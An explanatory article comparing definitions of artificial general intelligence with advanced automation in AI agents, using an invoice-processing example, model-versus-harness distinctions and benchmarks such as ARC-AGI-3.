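# Telling advanced automation from artificial general intelligence in AI agents

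## Automation, agents and general intelligence: the terms

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do, whatever its method and however narrow its range. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with human-level ability across a very wide range of tasks, although researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and what counts as human level. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions on a computer, have made the two harder to tell apart. An agent may complete hours of office work or programming unattended, and an onlooker can see this as either very good automation or the beginnings of general intelligence. The dispute drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in effect that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's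 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

### One task done four ways

A company that receives several hundred supplier invoices a month needs somebody to read each one, check it against the purchase order (what the company asked for) and the goods receipt (what arrived), query any mismatch, and pay.

A fixed script can do part of this. A programmer writes down the steps once: open the file, take the number in the box marked "total", compare it with the purchase order, and queue the payment. Businesses call this robotic process automation. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes it as the execution of pre-defined steps against relatively stable interfaces. Stability matters because if a supplier moves the total to the second page, the script stops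 or copies the wrong number.

A chatbot can usually find the total wherever it appears on an invoice, but it takes no action. The clerk pastes in an invoice and asks whether the delivery charge should be taxed, or asks for a polite letter to a supplier who has billed twice. The clerk still opens the accounts system, decides what to do and pays.

An agent takes over the whole sequence. It reads the invoice, looks up the order and the receipt, finds that the supplier delivered ninety boxes but billed for a hundred, and drafts a query. It pays matching invoices up to a limit of, say, 500 euros, and a person approves anything larger. Koch and Wellbrock recommend roughly this arrangement once a firm has stable controls, with the agent executing narrowly defined standard cases alone and passing every deviation to a person. They list autonomous high-value payments as an unsuitable place to start.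 Their position paper is not based on a field study, so it offers advice about prudent design but no evidence of how well such agents perform.

The fourth system could also do the invoices. Unlike the first three, it could then move to a different job, such as recruitment, customs paperwork or planning the warehouse shifts, and become competent with the handover notes and few weeks of practice that a new employee gets. No engineer would have to rebuild it. Whether any existing system can do this is disputed.

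All four automate something, even if only the drafting of a letter, so automation and AGI are not opposites. An AGI put to work would automate nearly everything. To tell the agent from the fully general system, an observer would have to see how each handles jobs outside accounts, because even ten thousand invoices paid without an error would show only that a system is good at invoices.

### Performance, generality and autonomy

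People who call AI "advanced" often conflate three properties that are separate in the invoice example. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn to do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing, approving or correcting it.

The first two terms come as a pair in *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Somebody has to set that threshold before anyone can say how general a system is, and lowering it makes the same system count as more general.

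Performance and generality are separate properties, and a system can easily have one without the other. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser observed that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The *Levels of AGI* framework covers both kinds of system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites its rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a narrow system at the "Virtuoso" level, which requires the skill of the 99th percentile. The general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the framework's lowest level. Their makers have since replaced those systems, but the rating illustrates how a broad system can rank far below a narrow one.

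A thermostat has autonomy but little else. It switches the heating on and off all winter, unattended, using the single rule that it should heat below 19 degrees. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, call such systems reactive. They have no internal model of their surroundings and respond to each stimulus using condition-action rules. Purely reactive systems can act only in situations their designer anticipated, a known weakness that the invoice script shares.

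The table applies the three properties to the four ways of handling invoices.

| System | Performance on invoices | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Near perfect on the layouts its programmer foresaw, useless on others | One task | High: it can run overnight |
| Chatbot | Good at explaining an invoice, never completes one | Wide: it answers questions about most desks' work | Almost none: the clerk takes every action |
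| Agent with a payment limit | Depends on how it copes with exceptions | Uncertain: its tools reach only the accounts systems | High up to the limit, low above it |
| System that can move to any desk | At least that of a competent clerk | Very wide | Whatever the employer grants |

People most often overlook the last cell. A company could give a fully general system no authority to spend money, much as it might with a new recruit. *Levels of AGI* allows for this case. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the framework grades autonomy separately, as a dimension of the relation between people and the system, and does not require it for any level. A long unattended run is therefore direct evidence of autonomy but only indirect evidence of generality. In the usual business sense, even a highly autonomous system acts within limits that people have set. ISACA,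 a professional association for IT auditors, warns that readers often misread "autonomous" as "independent of humans".

### Model, harness and agent

The model is the trained network. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, but it cannot open a file or send a payment on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and loop of actions. An agent is a model and a harness together, pursuing a goal.

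The harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the goal ("process today's invoices"), the company's rules and a list of tools, such as one that looks up a purchase order and one that sends a payment. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, and the model's next reply depends on that result. The loop continues until the task is complete or the harness reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2024, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in such a loop. The harness can also enforce the payment limit, with a line of code in the payment tool that blocks any sum above 500 euros, whatever the model requests.

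Some products built on a language model are instead what Anthropic calls workflows, systems in which code that a programmer wrote beforehand fixes the order of the steps. In an invoice workflow, for example, the code first calls the model to extract the supplier, the date and the total, then checks that the items add up. It calls the model again to classify the invoice as routine or disputed, and sends it down the matching branch.

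In an agent, by contrast, the model picks the next step. If the goods receipt is missing, a workflow can handle the case only if it has a branch for it, while an agent may search the mailbox and then write to the warehouse. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, since Anthropic classifies as a workflow a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into pieces that no programmer specified and hands them to other models.

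The vocabulary is even looser outside Anthropic. Lassiter and Bent found no accepted definition of "agent", and they set Anthropic's definition beside OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Taken literally, OpenAI's definition would include the invoice script that runs overnight, which contains no model, while Anthropic's would exclude it. Buyers can therefore learn little about what a product can do from the label "agent".

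Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on an environment, and some researchers prefer to ask how much of it a system has. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree with four conditions. The system interacts with its environment, operates without direct outside control (autonomy), adapts, and follows goals or objectives. A thermostat interacts with its environment and operates without direct control, and its target temperature is arguably a goal, but it does not adapt because it learns nothing from experience. Wissuchek and Zschech judge these conditions from behaviour, without assuming mental states, so calling a system agentic in their sense does not imply that it wants anything.

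The division between model and harness also affects who or what gets credit for a result. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for a test of software repairs, the model kept making mistakes with file locations after the agent moved to a different folder. The engineers left the model unchanged and stopped the mistakes by making the tool accept only full file paths, which start from the top of the file system.

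In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system for general intelligence, rather than the model alone. Developers often keep the inner workings of their products secret, the parts may not separate cleanly, and a score for the bare model would not represent what users get. Burnell and colleagues concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends, awkwardly, on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system searches the internet during a history quiz, the quiz tests its ability to search, not its memory. They ask that, as a minimum, the people in the comparison group have the same tools. Their case for testing whole systems seems right for agents, but it means that anyone who claims a certain model is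 AGI must also specify the harness it was running in.

### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It describes AI systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues reproduce this definition without the words "industrial or military", which hides the fact that Gubrud was thinking about the replacement of people at work. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious.

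The phrase spread through a book on AI with broad capabilities that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He e-mailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. The editors decided against "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used that term in a debate about whether machines have minds, and partly because calling existing systems "weak AI" seemed insulting to the people who built them. Goertzel also had reservations about "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

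Their book defined AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were created. Gubrud had required only that a system be usable wherever a human mind would otherwise be needed. The two founding definitions therefore differed on whether AGI requires autonomy.

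Since then the meaning of AGI has become more demanding. Gubrud himself expected that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not tire and its owner could copy it without twenty years of schooling. Many people now treat that expected consequence of AGI as its definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean what he would call artificial superintelligence, and one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires a system to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. But Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, still means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig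 argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already qualified as AGI.

The term "AGI" covers both chatbots that are several years old and machines that would outdo every human expert. A company can therefore claim AGI in the weaker sense while its audience understands the stronger one, and a sceptic can refute the stronger claim without addressing the weaker one.

Anyone judging such a claim first needs to know where the boundary lies: which tasks count, what level of performance is required, and whether the system must be autonomous. They also need a way to measure a system against that boundary, which is difficult because success on tasks the system was set up to do is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. Whether law and policy need the boundary at all is also an open question. Two companies may have signed a contract that depends on the meaning of "AGI", but a regulator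 looking at an agent with access to a bank account may care far more about the payment limit than about whether the agent could learn to plan warehouse shifts.

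## Choosing a definition of AGI that a system can fail

A definition of AGI helps check a claim only if some possible result would show that the system falls short. The AGI Society notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The leading definitions measure different things: the work a system does, the breadth of its skills, its mental abilities, how efficiently it learns, or its success across every environment a computer could simulate. The same agent can therefore meet one definition and fail another.

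### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system fails this definition if people still do most of that work better, or if it needs a person to steer it.

Applying the test means settling several points that the sentence leaves open, so two honest assessors could agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts. "Most" could refer to tasks, occupations, hours or wages. "Humans" could mean average workers or specialists. If physical work counts, a system that outperforms everyone at desk work may still fail because it cannot do manual jobs such as bricklaying.

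This is also the definition closest to automation, because it is based on what gets done, regardless of how a system became able to do it. Because the word "systems" is plural, enough advanced automation could count as AGI. A company could build five hundred specialised agents, each better than people at one kind of job and useless at the rest, and could argue that together they qualified, even if none of them could move from invoices to customs paperwork.

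OpenAI has also used looser definitions. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a post about the company's new legal structure, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". An agent that outperformed people at most jobs but needed approval for every step would arguably meet their definition, though it would fail the charter's. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both work and autonomy. When Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he could have been using any of the three definitions.

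### Levels of performance and generality

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. In *Position*, the conference version of the framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) drew on existing definitions to derive six principles that a good definition should satisfy. Lassiter and Bent report that the framework classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, and that physical abilities increase a system's generality but are not required.

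The grid has two columns, narrow and general, and its rows are levels of performance. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. For invoice processing, skilled adults are people who can do accounts, so a system that only outperformed people without that skill would not be Competent.

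*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with examples. The narrow column lists the 1971 rule-based program SHRDLU as Emerging, the grammar checker Grammarly as Expert, and the chess computer Deep Blue as Virtuoso. The general column has entries only at Emerging, including ChatGPT.

Under this framework, advanced automation belongs in the narrow column however well it performs. A system fails to be Competent AGI, for example, if it falls below the median skilled adult on too many tasks. But someone has to choose the tasks, and an agent's maker could help it pass by choosing tasks that agents do well.

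Agents also fit awkwardly into the grid's two columns. An agent that handles accounts, e-mail, spreadsheets and programming but cannot run a meeting is neither as narrow as a chess computer nor as general as a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for this reason in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and propose five degrees of generality based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a third column between the two for "specialized generalists", with the medical system MedGemini as an early example. Both changes let an assessor record that an agent has become more general without declaring it AGI.

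### Ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a person's mind instead of a person's output. It counts a system as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and deep as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most modern intelligence tests draw on this theory.

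Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from this map, leaving out physical abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the selection to a standard list of sixteen broad abilities, minus six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
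|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information just received | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
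| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so these scores are out of date, but writers still cite them. An Infobae column from October 2026 quotes 27% and 57%, and *A minimal dynamical model* also relies on the 2025 figures. One likely reason is that there is no program to rerun on each new model. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks on which people grade a system by hand, using the best tests available, and accept that different graders may reach different totals.

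The zero for memory storage is the most relevant score for judging agents. A tester might ask a system to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, or to recall an address mentioned that morning. An invoice agent that had to be reminded every day that one supplier bills in Swiss francs would fail in the same way, even if it handled each day's invoices perfectly.

Any total below 100 is a failure, which makes this definition much easier to fail than the charter's, and perhaps too easy. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a full score represents somebody who has mastered every tested dimension, which is more than a college degree requires. Plenty of well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus or cannot keep a musical beat, so a system could match most well-educated adults and still fail.

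Hendrycks and colleagues deny that their AGI score directly predicts automation. They reserve a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also reject profit as a measure of AGI, which they connect with the threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. An agent could therefore replace a whole accounts department and still score far below 100. Their definition also omits autonomy, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for adjudicating AGI claims, criticizes it for not stating whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough.

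### What an average can hide

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and 0% in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, giving 900 / 10 = 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so the single zero makes the result 0%. The choice of mean therefore determines whether the system appears close to AGI or far from it.

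Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, warning that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'". They advise publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights more generally. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points towards AGI from that domain, even if it retained nothing from one session to the next.

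Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total instead. His complaint is that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, when a mind with no lasting memory cannot compensate by being good at algebra. He replaces the mean with a family of means:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of domains, $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and $p$ controls how much high scores can offset low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, at $p = -1$. Fourati's final measure is the formula's average over $p$ from −1 to 1.

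GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. Their arithmetic means in his paper are 27% and 58%, though Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57%.

The result for any system with a zero depends partly on a constant that has nothing to do with the system. To keep the formula from collapsing, Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of a full score. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although it scores zero in one domain. With the same floor, the system with nine perfect scores and no memory gets a geometric mean of about 25% and scores about 38% on Fourati's combined measure. A floor of one thousandth would raise its geometric mean to 50%.

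Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its score of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to a score of about 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak support because it rests on only two near-matches, on different tests, and there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to be on the same scale as an average of mental abilities.

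Fourati's argument about bottlenecks holds up better than his figures. He simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a memory-storage score of 30%. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to roughly 55%. Readers will find the geometric mean's larger rise more sensible if they believe that memory is what keeps agents from being general, but not if they see it as one skill among many. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence.

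### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework avoids the problem by not averaging across abilities. Burnell and colleagues define ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

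Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties, ideally private tasks that cannot have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate what share of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, which produces a profile with one position per faculty.

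Burnell and colleagues hold that a system lagging behind people in even one of ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence, which gives a system a clear way to fail. They do not set a pass mark for AGI, but they discuss two demanding profiles, one above the human median in all ten faculties and the other at the 99th percentile in all ten.

Even the easier profile requires beating the median in all ten faculties, which few people do. Half the sample beats the median in any one faculty, but if the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat it in all ten. People who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, so the true share would be larger, but still a minority. A system with this profile would therefore have a better all-round record than most of the adults in the comparison.

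Nobody has yet used the framework to settle a claim. The paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues' approach also conflicts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues over agents that keep notes. Many harnesses save information to a file and feed it back to the model in later sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds of this kind "capability contortions". Their examples include using very long inputs in place of lasting memory and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. They argue that these workarounds hide a weakness and break down when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues test how well the whole system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it stores that information.

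So an invoice agent that correctly consulted its notes about the Swiss supplier could pass as having memory under one approach, but under the other the notes would count as compensation for a lack of memory. Buyers probably care more about the behaviour than the mechanism. But a test of behaviour must run long enough, and give the agent enough to remember, to reveal a weak mechanism.

### Learning from little experience

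François Chollet argues that all such scores measure the wrong thing if they ignore how a system acquired its abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns what it starts with into new skills, and treats skill itself as only the output.

His definition has four parts. The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system starts with, such as rules a programmer supplied. Experience is the practice or data it receives. Generalization difficulty is how far new tasks differ from what its priors and experience prepared it for. A system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill over the same scope with fewer priors and less experience, or if it can handle greater generalization difficulty.

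Suppose two systems both reach 98% accuracy on the invoices of a company new to them, but the first needed a million labelled invoices from that company and the second needed only a handover note and ten examples. They would score equally on a test of work done, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The best automation fits his warning that unlimited priors or experience can produce high skill at any number of tasks with hardly any ability to generalize.

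The AI researcher Joscha Bach denies that current systems are AGI, based on a similar intuition. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet, and would have read far less than a person has.

A system fails Chollet's test if it needs much more practice than people do to learn the same unfamiliar task. His definition uses humans, with human-like priors, as the reference point but sets no threshold for AGI. It is also difficult to apply to commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data and so cannot tell how new a task is to the model. Test designers can avoid this problem by inventing tasks, such as the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

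*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. A surgeon of sixty may learn new techniques more slowly than a student and still be the better surgeon. An employer who needs an operation done today cares about the surgeon's current skill, but the ability to learn matters more when the employer cannot predict next year's work.

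### Success in every computable environment

The most general definition is also the most mathematical. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

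The symbols mean the following:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $\pi$ is the agent, treated purely as a rule. Given everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, also a rule. Given the history, it assigns probabilities to what the agent observes next and to the reward it receives.
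- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1. The reward stands in for the goal.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment receives. Every additional bit of program length halves it.
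- $\sum$ is an instruction to add up the weighted rewards over all the environments in $E$.

To illustrate an environment, Legg and Hutter describe a game in which somebody tosses two coins each round. The agent guesses how many will land heads and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

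The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them, so an ordinary average does not exist. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An expected reward of 0.9 in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe adds 0.9 / 1,024, or about 0.0009, to the agent's score. The same reward in a 20-bit environment adds less than a millionth.

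Narrow automation scores badly on this measure because a system such as a chess machine earns little reward outside a small part of $E$. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Yet no product can pass or fail this test, because the formula ranks agents along a scale and has no threshold for "human level" or "AGI". Nor can anyone calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment, which Legg and Hutter name as the main drawback. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the measure is computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it, so building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

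The preference for simplicity is also open to objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting environments by simplicity fits poorly with the question of whether an agent can do people's jobs. An accounts office, with its suppliers, tax rules and colleagues, would take a very long program to describe and would therefore count for almost nothing, while coin-guessing games would dominate the score.

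### Whether AGI needs a definition

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the field should not organise itself around AGI. Their table of competing definitions shows how little agreement there is about what AGI means. One definition, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, requires flexibility together with "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a human's. The OpenAI charter's definition does not mention reliability. The paper also discusses an account by Attard-Frost in which intelligence depends on values and on who measures it. If that is right, choosing between the charter and the ten domains depends partly on what we value, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

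In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because those effects depend on how firms and institutions adopt the technology. On that view, a government that waits for AGI before acting will get no clear sign that it has arrived.

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, so a machine with human abilities would not be general either. Goertzel, who helped to spread the term "AGI", makes a similar point when he tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

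These objections weaken the idea of one true line that every system either has or has not crossed more than they weaken a definition stated openly and used for a limited purpose. A speed limit is also arbitrary, and drivers can still break it. Researchers' dislike of the term won't make it go away, since executives announce AGI and investors listen. Huang and Brockman gave no definition when they made their claims, so no evidence could show them to be right or wrong. The Infobae column suggests answering any such announcement by asking which definition the speaker is using. That won't end the disagreement, but it will show what the speaker still has to demonstrate.

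### Matching the definition to the decision

The choice becomes easier once someone has a decision to make, because each decision depends on a different property of the system.

| Decision | Suitable definition | Result that should count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents can take over a department's work | The charter's test, narrowed to that work | Staff do better on a sample of real cases, or the agent needs steering |
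| Whether to believe a claim of human-like breadth | The ten domains or DeepMind's ten faculties, reported as a profile | Any ability falls below a mark agreed in advance |
| Whether a system will cope with work nobody has planned yet | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | It needs far more practice than a new employee |
| How a system ranks against others over many kinds of task | *Levels of AGI* | It misses the chosen percentile on an agreed list of tasks |
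| How an ideal agent would behave, as a matter of theory | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | None: it ranks agents and has no pass mark |

A test on the department's own cases is more useful to it than any general score. Burnell and colleagues stress that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the workflow it will be used for. Some decisions do not require a definition of AGI at all. A finance director setting the agent's payment limit needs to know how often the agent pays the wrong supplier, and its score for musical rhythm would not help with that decision.

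The assessor should fix the definition of AGI before seeing the scores, whichever definition is used. Musser recalls that researchers used to redraw the boundary of general intelligence after each advance to keep machines outside it, whereas the leading laboratories have lately been trying to erase it. An assessor who has already seen the scores can also choose the method that gives the preferred result. From almost identical domain scores for GPT-5, an enthusiast can report 57%, a sceptic 16%, and Fourati 24%, each with a respectable reason for the method.

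*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the ten-domain approach offers some protection against this. Psychologists established its structure beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the domains in which a favoured system does badly. Any legitimate change has to be declared as a revision. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes a similar approach with a scale that runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4. The levels have numerical conditions, and before the audit period begins, the assessor must publish a key threshold for how much capability a system gains from its resources. A script that runs almost entirely unattended can still be at level 0, because it breaks when its surroundings change slightly.

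Its numbers are debatable, but an assessor can use its procedure with any of the definitions. Before the test, they would write down which model and harness they are judging, which tasks count, which people form the comparison group and what tools those people may use. They would also write down how the scores will be combined and what result would lead them to conclude that the system is not AGI.

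## Testing how a system handles tasks it has never met

A system can do well on a task because it practised that kind of task in training or because it can work out new tasks. An observer cannot tell which when the task is familiar. An invoice agent that copes with a new supplier's layout may have seen thousands of similar layouts in training, and even its developers may not know whether it did. If nothing in its training resembles the task, practice cannot explain its success, so success is evidence of an ability to learn. Testers therefore use new kinds of tasks to apply Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

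Tasks do not stay novel for long. In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly on these until late 2024. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, to run the tests. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second.

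The foundation believes that practice explains part of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the foundation's current test, describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The model would then be familiar with this kind of puzzle even if the official test puzzles stayed secret. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of bare numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning paired 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does. This suggests that the puzzles were common in the training data, though it does not show that anyone put them there to raise the score.

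### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, uses games in place of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

ARC-AGI-3 tests four abilities, exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, which an invented example can illustrate. A small blue shape sits in a maze, and a matching shape, rotated, sits behind a barrier. The player explores by pressing each key to see what happens. One key moves the shape left, and crossing a yellow tile rotates it a quarter turn. Modelling means using such observations to work out a general rule that predicts what the next yellow tile will do. Goal-setting means guessing, without being told, that the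 shape probably has to match the one behind the barrier. Planning means choosing a route over the right number of yellow tiles and changing it if the barrier stays shut.

The designers assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a basic grasp of shapes and gravity and an understanding that objects persist and that some things act with intent. They leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy enough for a player to learn the controls, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

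To guard against easy success, the designers rejected levels that random key-pressing would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. They also treated two games as too alike if a single program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. The finished benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

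### Counting moves against people

A player earns credit for finishing a level and loses credit for wasting moves on it. The score for one completed level is

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

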